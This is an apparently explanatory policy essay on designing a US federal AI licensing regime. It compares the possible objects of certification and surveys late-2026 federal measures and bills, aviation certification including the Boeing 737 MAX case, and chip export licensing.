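# What a Federal AI License Should Certify: Chips, Facilities, Data, Algorithms, Models, Uses or Developers

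## What a license certifies, and what federal law requires now

AI licensing is the proposal that governments should require a license to build, release or use certain kinds of artificial intelligence. A license is government permission to do something that is illegal without it, and the government can suspend or revoke it. Pharmacists and nuclear plant operators need licenses, but most software developers do not.

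The United States has no general license for AI. The idea dates to at least 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Federal officials then became less supportive because they worried that regulation would slow the technology. By December 2026 the idea was back in Congress, in a bill that would forbid releasing an advanced model without approval.

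Anyone drafting an AI licensing law has to decide early what the license will cover. A license usually rests on one or more certificates, which are official findings that a particular thing meets a stated standard. For AI, that thing could be a chip, a data center, a dataset, an algorithm, a trained model, a particular use or a whole company. The choice matters because inspecting a chip, for example, does not show what a model will tell a nurse.

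### Four questions

A restaurant's county health permit, for example, typically covers one kitchen at one address, so the kitchen is the object of certification, the thing an inspector examines and vouches for. Selling food to the public is the trigger, the test that decides who falls under the rules. The owner is the holder, who has the permit in their name and answers for breaches. The county inspector is the examiner. The owner needs a new permit if the restaurant moves across the street, even with the same cooks and menu, but not if the head cook quits.

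What a license certifies also determines which changes require safety to be reassessed. A certificate for an AI model ought to lapse when the developer retrains the model, while a certificate for the developer would remain valid after retraining but might lapse if the developer dismissed its security staff.

In AI debates, people most often confuse what triggers a regulation with what it regulates. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the summary in Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That count only determines which systems the Department of Energy would test for dangerous behavior. A passing grade would be about a system's behavior, not the computing power used to train it.

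A license's holder can also differ from its object. A model cannot pay a fine or answer a subpoena, so a company has to hold the model's license, and if several companies contributed to the product, the law has to pick one. The examiner could be a government employee, an auditor hired by the company, or an independent verification organization, which is a private body that the government accredits to audit AI developers or models. Two laws with the same object, trigger and holder could still differ greatly in strength if they use different examiners.

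A license is also easy to confuse with registration, disclosure rules, audits and liability. Registration tells the registrar who is active, but gives it no ground to refuse anyone who completes the form. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws of this type in California, New York and Illinois, which center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An audit produces an opinion, and some other rule or contract determines whether a bad opinion has consequences. Liability applies after the harm, when a court makes the company pay. In October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A license requires a developer to wait for approval, whereas liability alone lets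 it release whatever it likes and risk a lawsuit.

### From chip to hospital

An invented case makes the candidates easier to compare. A developer rents a data center to train a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A thief copies the model some weeks before its planned release, but the developer still releases it on schedule. A startup then adapts it into a triage assistant, which helps emergency-room nurses decide which patients need a doctor first and suggests starting doses of common drugs. The startup tests the assistant on several thousand patient records, but none are from people with kidney failure. The suggested doses are too high for these patients because their bodies clear many drugs slowly.

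A certificate that catches one of these failures may well miss the other, because the two have almost nothing in common. The dosing error comes from a gap in a small company's tests and hurts identifiable patients in one hospital. The theft happens months earlier at a different company, and nobody can say whom it will hurt because that depends on the thief.

Production begins with chips, specialized processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Each chip is a physical object with a manufacturer and a serial number, and an examiner could certify its design or its built-in security features. A training facility is a data center, or a linked group of them, with enough of these chips to train frontier models and the power, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine. An inspector can visit it in person. In the example, the developer rents the facility, so an inspector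 would care about both the landlord's control of physical access and the developer's control of the files.

The dataset and the algorithm are harder to inspect in person. The dataset is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learns. The algorithm is the code that lays out the structure of the network and the procedure for adjusting it. Both exist as files before training starts, so an examiner could study either one before there is a trained model to test.

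Training uses chips, data and algorithms to produce a model. The program makes a prediction about a piece of the data, measures how far off it was, and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers so that the next prediction is better. It repeats this for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and figures like 10^26 refer to that total. Because training is an activity rather than an object, a permit for it would have to attach to the facility where the run takes place, the company that orders it, or a written plan for the run.

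Training produces the weights, which are the final values of the numbers it adjusts. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. The model is the first object in the chain whose behavior an examiner can test, by giving it tasks and watching what it does. It is also the easiest to steal, because the weights are a file and a copy works as well as the original.

The startup then writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to the hospital's patient records and builds a screen for the nurses. It may also train the model further on medical examples, which changes the weights. Someone then has to decide whether a certificate for the original model still covers the altered version. The result is a system, which consists of one or more models and the tools, instructions and software around them.

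The deployment context comes last. It is the purpose, setting and users for which someone deploys the system, which here means busy nurses in one emergency department and any patient who arrives. Nobody further up the chain needs to know that the model will ever suggest a dose.

The basic case for licensing the developer is that it makes the decisions at most steps in this sequence, though it is not a step itself, and can keep making them well or badly after any single product has passed its test.

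### The federal position in December 2026

No federal law requires AI developers to get approval before they train or release a model. Some related activities require permission, such as exporting the most advanced chips to certain countries. The government relies on agreements to oversee models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models before public release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed up in 2024. In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements also provide for tests after release.

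On June 2, 2026, President Trump expanded on the practice with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners and is not tied to the date of public launch.

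The order applies to models, and whether a model is covered depends on its result on a secret test of cyber skill. A model that is modest at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could therefore fall outside it. The federal government examines the models but issues no permit, so there is no license holder. Section 3(c) rules out any reading of the section that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause governs only how officials and courts read that section of the order, and it does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

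*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "voluntary in form" and the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. It was not the first, because the CAISI agreements came a month earlier. The phrase "voluntary in form" has held up better, as later accounts suggest that the process is not voluntary in practice. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, described a bill for mandatory approval as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. ARI campaigns for regulation and Transformer's writers favor it, and neither passage names a model that the government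 held back. If they are right, developers face the delay of a license without the protections of a published standard, a written finding or an obvious route of appeal. The order would not help them, because section 5(c) says that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

The other federal instrument is an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump signed at the end of September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House announced some on December 3 after meeting with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor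 model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim" to have had an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models so that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the accord applies more to the company than to any model, because the team, the auditor and the committee all belong to an organization and stay in place from one model to the next. A company's obligations begin when it signs. Each company hires its own auditor, and as Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company that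 misses every date breaks a promise to the White House but no law, although the administration has considered making the accord binding, as Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### The proposals nearest to a license

Several proposals in Congress would go further, and nearly all of them focus on the model. They differ over who examines it and what must happen before a finished model can be released.

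| Proposal | Object | Examiner | What stands before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks, September 2026 | The most capable models, and the developer's precautions | In dispute | A possible government block, open to challenge in court |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Systems above a computing threshold | Department of Energy | Mandatory testing |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier models, and the pace of their development | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal standards, and a possible block by the Commerce Secretary |
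| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organizations | Approval |

A power to block a model and a duty to get approval for it differ in what happens when the government does nothing. If officials can only block, a model is released unless someone finds a problem in time and is ready to defend the finding. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work this way, and the government would have to justify each one, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Under a license, a model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it, even if the regulator is understaffed or undecided, and both the burden of proof and the consequences of delay shift to the developer.

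Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe and give companies a right to go to federal court, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The bill would also create a "duty of care", an obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would bar states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The secretary would then be examining the developer's conduct rather than what the model does.

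The senators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. In mid-September the dispute continued and there was still no published text, as Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills under consideration, and the Senate negotiators' bill was not among them.

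Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is older and firmer about requiring tests before release. Developers above the threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and fines for noncompliance would start at $1 million a day. The bill would not create a license, but its text on Congress.wiki calls for a plan, based on the test results, that would recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures", so the government would decide what to certify after testing.

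Another bill, which again focuses on the model, would set up an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Access alone would make the board an examiner. It would be a licensing body only if it could also refuse permission for a release. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone beyond licensing with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban has to define what it forbids, as a license has to define what it covers, but it gives developers no certificate to apply for.

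Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 with a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval to release an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would evaluate it. The license would cover the model at the point of release. In the hypothetical case, the thief copies the weights before then, when the developer may not yet have applied for approval.

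Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules. A discussion draft of the full text followed on December 2, according to a release from Beyer on Targeted News Service.

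According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. This would move testing earlier, since developers use new models internally well before customers see them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight over development. Testing a finished model could not show whether the company had complied. An examiner would have to observe the company at work, so this part of the draft already regulates the developer.

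Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once.

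## How aviation divides safety among several certificates

The AI bills before Congress focus mostly on one object, the model. By contrast, the U.S. Code lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, issue certificates for pilots and other workers, aircraft designs, factories, individual aircraft, airlines, airports and "air agencies", a category that includes repair shops. A passenger on an ordinary flight relies on nearly all of these. The system is probably the fullest example of one regulator dividing a safety problem among many certificates, and at least one AI proposal copies the central one.

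### What each certificate covers

| Certificate or approval | What the applicant submits | What the FAA checks | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Design data, safety analyses, test results | Whether the design meets safety standards | A dangerous design |
| Production | Quality manuals, factory layouts, organization charts | Whether the factory can repeat the design | Bad manufacturing |
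| Airworthiness | One registered, finished aircraft | Whether it matches the design and is fit to fly | A defect in that aircraft |
| Parts approval | Drawings and test reports for a part | Whether the part meets the standards and the maker can reproduce it | A substandard part |
| Pilot or mechanic | Proof of training and experience | Knowledge and skill, plus a pilot's health | An incompetent person |
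| Airline | Manuals, training and maintenance programs, managers' qualifications | Whether the airline can run flights safely | Poor training, upkeep or planning |
| Repair station | A manual and a list of the work it will do | Facilities, tools, records and staff | A bad repair |
| Design and production organization (repealed in 2020) | Evidence of engineering ability and safeguards | Whether the company can judge its own compliance | A company that certifies its own unsafe work |

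Most of the engineering judgment goes into the type certificate. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues one when it finds that an aircraft, engine or propeller is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets minimum standards. A factory gets a production certificate when the FAA finds that the duplicates it makes will conform to that approved design. An owner gets an airworthiness certificate when the FAA finds that a particular aircraft conforms to the design and is in condition for safe operation. An airplane built exactly to a flawed design could therefore meet the requirements for both.

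Parts have their own approvals. A company that did not build an airplane can seek a parts manufacturer approval to sell replacement parts for it. A technical standard order authorization covers equipment, such as seats and radios, that meets a published minimum standard. The authorization does not permit installation in a particular airplane, because a radio that meets the standard can still interfere with nearby instruments.

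The certificates for people and operators cover what happens after the aircraft leaves the factory. A US airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flight time. An FAA board also decides what training pilots need for each type of aircraft, including the extra training for each new variant, according to congressional analyst Elias's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). FAA inspectors use the board's findings when they review an airline's training plan, so a finding about the design affects what the airline has to teach.

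Congress also tried certifying the companies that design aircraft. It created a design organization certificate in 2003 and extended it to production in 2012. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) required the FAA to examine whether a company had adequate "engineering, design, and production capabilities, standards, and safeguards". A company that passed could certify that its own aircraft met the standards, and the FAA could rely on that certification. The FAA set up a committee on the idea in 2006 and cancelled the committee's order in 2015, according to the agency's *Certified Design Organization (CDO) Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2006). Congress repealed the certificate in December 2020.

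### Type certification step by step

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate. It also applies for a production certificate and describes its factories. The FAA assigns a project manager and makes an early assessment of the risks.

The two sides then settle the certification basis, the set of rules that this design has to meet. Standards exist for large airplanes, small airplanes and helicopters. If a design has a feature that they don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The FAA can also accept an alternative that gives an equivalent level of safety, or grant an exemption. Officials record these negotiations in documents called issue papers.

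Settling the certification basis is the slow part of certifying an unusual aircraft. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated exchanges between designer and agency over electric aircraft that take off vertically, with volumes of reliability data to support each proposed standard. In December 2025 Troy Nehls, who chairs the House aviation subcommittee, said none of these aircraft had a type certificate yet. An AI licensing body would start from a similar position, because no federal regulation specifies how a frontier model must behave.

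The manufacturer then writes a compliance plan, which explains how it will show that the design complies with each rule in the basis, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates these methods and sets acceptance criteria before it receives the evidence. The order matters because a company that chooses its tests after seeing the results can usually find some that it passes.

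While the manufacturer builds the aircraft, the FAA audits its factory and quality system. Inspectors also check that prototypes match the drawings, because testing an aircraft that doesn't match would reveal little about the design. The manufacturer submits its engineering data and safety assessments and runs extensive ground and flight tests. The FAA then issues a type inspection authorization and oversees flight tests. The manufacturer must correct any problems that turn up.

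At the end of type certification, the manufacturer completes the flight manual and certifies that its data show compliance, a duty Congress wrote into law in 2024. A final board meets, and the FAA issues the type certificate, which can include safety terms and the aircraft's essential performance figures. In the last phase, the FAA issues a production certificate, which authorizes the manufacturer to build the design in quantity.

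A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, so the FAA relies on surveillance to find problems that testing missed. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects. The agency looks for patterns in the reports and can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to inspect, repair or replace something. Under the U.S. Code, it can also reinspect an aircraft, a production certificate holder or a repair shop at any time.

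### When the design changes

Manufacturers usually modify an existing airplane by stretching it, fitting new engines or replacing the electronics, instead of designing a new one. Repeating the whole certification process each time would be slow, so the FAA can approve a change through an amended or supplemental type certificate. According to Elias, the agency can do this when it believes the change is not extensive enough to need a substantially complete new investigation. The change generally has to meet the rules in force on the date of the application, but the FAA can waive some of them if the result is equally safe.

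An amended certificate updates the original, as when Boeing adds a new version of the 737. By law, a supplemental certificate consists of a change to a design the FAA has already approved. Its holder is often a different company, such as one that converts passenger jets to carry cargo. Anyone else who wants to make the same change needs the holder's permission.

If AI licensing followed this arrangement, the developer would keep its certificate for the original model. The startup with the triage assistant would need a supplemental certificate covering its additions and their effect on the model, and would be responsible for the missing tests on patients with kidney failure.

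The weakness is that examiners concentrate on what changed from the old design, and they may give a change only a limited review if the applicant describes it as small.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was the 12th derivative of that design, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure majority staff, 2020). None of the derivatives needed a completely new type certification.

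Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which affected how the nose pitched up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the nose seemed too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

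MCAS took its reading from only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that measure the direction of the oncoming air. A faulty vane could therefore make the software push the nose down in level flight. If the pilots countered it, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed again. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the software's authority over the stabilizer as three separate safety issues.

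The MAX first flew in January 2016. That March, partway through certification, Boeing revised the MCAS software so that it could act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer farther. In September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. The agency issued the amended type certificate on March 8, 2017, and airlines began flying the MAX in May.

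This kind of delegation was legal and had a long history. An FAA history traces private examiners back to 1927, and the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 let the agency delegate work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) expanded the tasks that organizations could take on and made more organizations eligible. The FAA argued that delegating routine work would free its own engineers for critical and novel technology, but it also delegated MCAS, which was both critical and novel.

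Type, production and airworthiness certification are formally separate checks, but by 2021 Boeing held delegated authority over all three. Its own employees were doing part of the examiner's work on each.

In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, false readings from the sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain reported several warnings afterward but did not mention cutting the power. The following day a new crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the airplane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

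Several certificates were relevant to the Lion Air crash. The sensor came from a Florida repair station, Xtra Aerospace, whose certificate the FAA revoked a year later because of poor records and a failure to show that it had adequate tools and trained staff. The airline's maintenance and the earlier crew's report mattered too. But the Ethiopian airplane had no known technical problems before its last flight. Both airplanes had a design that let one faulty sensor take control of the stabilizer, and type certification is the process meant to catch that flaw.

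Through surveillance, the FAA found the danger after the first crash but did not prevent the second. Within weeks of the first crash, it ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for pilots. Its risk analysis estimated 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the rate it considered acceptable. The agency concluded that the software needed a redesign but let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. It grounded the plane on March 13, 2019, after China and the European Union had already done so, and lifted the order 20 months later.

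#### What investigators found

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The House staff made the same point more angrily, arguing that if an airplane that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months, the rules were broken.

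The inspector general found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old designs. The agency also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to an earlier audit, Boeing had failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to the software, as quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Examiners can hardly give more dangerous changes closer review if only the applicant knows how dangerous each change is.

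Independence was another problem. The FAA says its designees are "legally distinct from" the companies that employ them and act independently. The inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure enough independence. The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, went further and blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it oversaw. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists pressure to keep up with Airbus and a culture of concealment among the House report's themes. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, even during recertification Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

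A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities recommended that the FAA review each change from the top down, examining its effects on the whole aircraft, the crew and their training, and consider how changes accumulate. The same advice applies to any regime that approves a product by reviewing only what is new.

#### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires manufacturers of large airplanes to give the FAA safety-critical information, even about work the FAA has delegated. This includes the design and failure modes of any system that operates a critical flight control "without being commanded by the flight crew", a description that fits MCAS. The flight manual must describe such systems and explain what to do when they fail. Manufacturers must also report discoveries and design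 changes that would alter what they told the agency.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A production certificate holder can face the same maximum for each aircraft it knowingly presents for an airworthiness certificate when the aircraft does not match the approved design. Congress also told the FAA to require, at the start of the process for an amended certificate, one document listing every new system and intended change known at that point.

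Congress kept delegation but restricted it. The act makes it illegal to interfere with company employees who do the FAA's work and requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. Legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile show that Congress also deleted an instruction to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual. That deletion and the repeal of the organization certificate reversed a long movement toward letting manufacturers certify themselves.

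The reforms are incomplete. In 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations from an expert panel on delegation, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). An international group proposed improvements to the rule on changed designs in 2022, according to the FAA's *Past News*. The inspector general recommended updating that rule for new technology, and the inspector general's website still lists the recommendation as open.

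### Where AI models differ from aircraft

Production and airworthiness certificates exist because factories make mistakes, such as leaving a bolt loose on one airplane in a hundred. Copying a model's weights causes almost no such errors, and anyone can confirm that the copies are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. These two certificates would therefore be of little use for AI.

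A small part of their job would remain, because a company might compress a model to save memory, run it on different chips or change the filters around it. Customers would get something slightly different from what the examiner tested. Aviation engineers face a similar problem when they train a neural network on powerful computers and run it on small ones in an aircraft. A regulator could require proof that the version in service behaves like the tested version, but that would be a condition of the model's certificate rather than a reason to inspect a factory.

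Easy copying also makes a dangerous model harder to recall than an airplane. Regulators could ground the MAX because airplanes are large, registered and easy to find. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

Aircraft also have an operating envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, weights and other conditions in which they can safely fly. Test pilots can fly an aircraft to the edges of this envelope and observe how it behaves. A general-purpose model has no such envelope. The same weights might draft a contract or suggest a drug dose, and nobody can list in advance all the conditions in which they will be used.

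The triage assistant is closer to an airplane because its examiner could list the kinds of patient, the drugs and the gaps to expect in medical records, and could require tests on kidney failure much as the FAA requires tests in icing conditions. Type certification therefore suits a system with a known use better than the frontier model underneath it. A regulator could still test a frontier model for a few specified dangers, such as skill at cyberattacks. Passing would mean only that the examiner had not found those dangers, a much narrower finding than that an airplane is safe to fly.

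Type certification also assumes that pilots want to land safely. Aviation deals with hijackers mostly by other means, such as airport screening. Some users of an AI model will try to make it do harm, so its examiner has to test it against deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

Changes to an AI model are also harder to isolate than changes to an aircraft. When an aircraft gets new engines, engineers can start with a list of the parts that the change touches, although Boeing's experience shows that such a review can go badly wrong. Further training can alter weights throughout a neural network, and training meant to improve a model's programming could change its medical advice. A supplemental certificate for a retrained model would need new tests of much more than the skill the developer meant to improve.

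### How aviation regulators approach neural networks

Manufacturers already want to use neural networks in aircraft, so aviation regulators have had to decide what evidence would justify allowing them. Their usual method for software depends on traceability. Engineers write down each requirement, link it to specific code and test that the code meets it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If a program has instructions for handling a failed sensor but no test simulates one, those instructions never run during testing, and engineers can see the gap in the coverage figure.

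A neural network puts every input through the same layers of arithmetic, and what it has learned is spread across the weights, so its response to a failed sensor is not in a separate block of code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. That score is almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next input. Engineers also cannot usually trace a given requirement to the weights that fulfill it.

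The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded by writing general guidance before approving applications. The guidance centers on "learning assurance", evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Applicants have to document where their data came from and show that it suits the intended conditions. They test the network on independent data and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. They also have to explain its outputs well enough for engineers and pilots to use them properly.

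Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A, where the harm could be catastrophic, down to level E, where there is no effect on safety. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning at level A or B. It also limits applicants to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers, and requires training to finish before the network goes into service.

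The FAA has worked from individual applications instead. One came from Collins Aerospace, which wanted to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a calculation that needed much more computing power. The company deliberately chose a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice. It submitted the network's design and intended operating conditions, a description of its data and training, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper. The network had to meet the usual standards even though it was only one component of a larger system.

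This approach depends on the operating conditions. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA study by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), uses the term "operational design domain" for the range of inputs that a network's designers intend it to handle. For the altitude adviser, engineers can describe that range and check whether the data cover it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Its first approvals are for fixed networks only. Researchers are still working on the new certification questions that retraining raises, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

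An international committee has been drafting a common standard. The first version is scheduled for mid-2026 and will cover only levels C and D. The FAA objected that the draft put too much weight on the development process and too little on the network that ends up in the aircraft. It wants measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Even for one kind of software, regulators disagree about how much certification should focus on the development process rather than the finished product.

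Frontier models are well outside what either agency is ready to approve. Developers train them on vast amounts of text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. EASA's guidance does not yet fully address reinforcement learning. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence an examiner should want for the simpler networks they studied, but even for those they do not say how much would be enough.

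## Licensing chips

Chips are far easier to count and control than model weights, because they are physical objects that can't be copied like files. The federal government already licenses many chip exports. But a "chip license" could mean at least four things.

| Kind of license | What the applicant submits | What the examiner checks | What it attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design approval | The chip's design, its security features and test results | Whether the features work and resist tampering | Chips of this design have the required features |
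| Sale or export license | The product, quantity, buyer and intended use | Whether the buyer, destination and use are acceptable | The transaction was acceptable when the government approved it |
| Registration | A serial number, an owner and an address | Whether the record matches the chip | This owner had this chip at this place at the last check |
| Built-in operating license | The chip's identity and a request for more time or operations | Whether the owner still qualifies | This chip may run until its allowance is gone |

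Design approval is the closest equivalent to an aircraft's type certificate. Unlike model weights, chips would also need a check on the factory. For example, if each chip is supposed to have its own secret key, someone has to confirm that the factory didn't reuse keys.

Registration would count as a license only if the registrar could refuse it. An export license is a real permission, but the government has less control over the chip once it arrives. A built-in license would keep working after the sale, but it is the least developed of the four approaches.

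### How export licenses work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. An exporter first checks whether its chip is on the control list, which depends largely on the chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

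The exporter then checks whether the destination, the buyer or the use requires a license. China is in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, and exporters need a license to send advanced chips there or to companies with headquarters there. The exporter applies and becomes the holder if BIS approves. The object of the license is the transaction, and the trigger is the combination of the chip's speed and destination. Nvidia can sell the same chip to a data center in Texas without a license, so the developer in the invented case could train its model in the United States without anyone holding one.

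BIS has expanded these controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Both parties agreed for years on keeping the best chips from China, until the Trump administration upended that consensus, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). By December 2026 the government was allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, the line of Nvidia chips at the center of the current dispute.

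### The diffusion rule and what replaced it

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers.

The rule covered facilities and models as well as chips, although only when they crossed a border or changed hands abroad. Operators of data centers could qualify as "validated end users". Those in middle-tier countries that wanted to run export-controlled frontier models would have needed extensive security measures from 2026, according to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The rule also created an export category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

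BIS never enforced the diffusion rule. In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, it announced that it would drop the rule and write another. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts still applied. On November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an interim final rule that took effect immediately, removed most of the diffusion rule, including the category for model weights.

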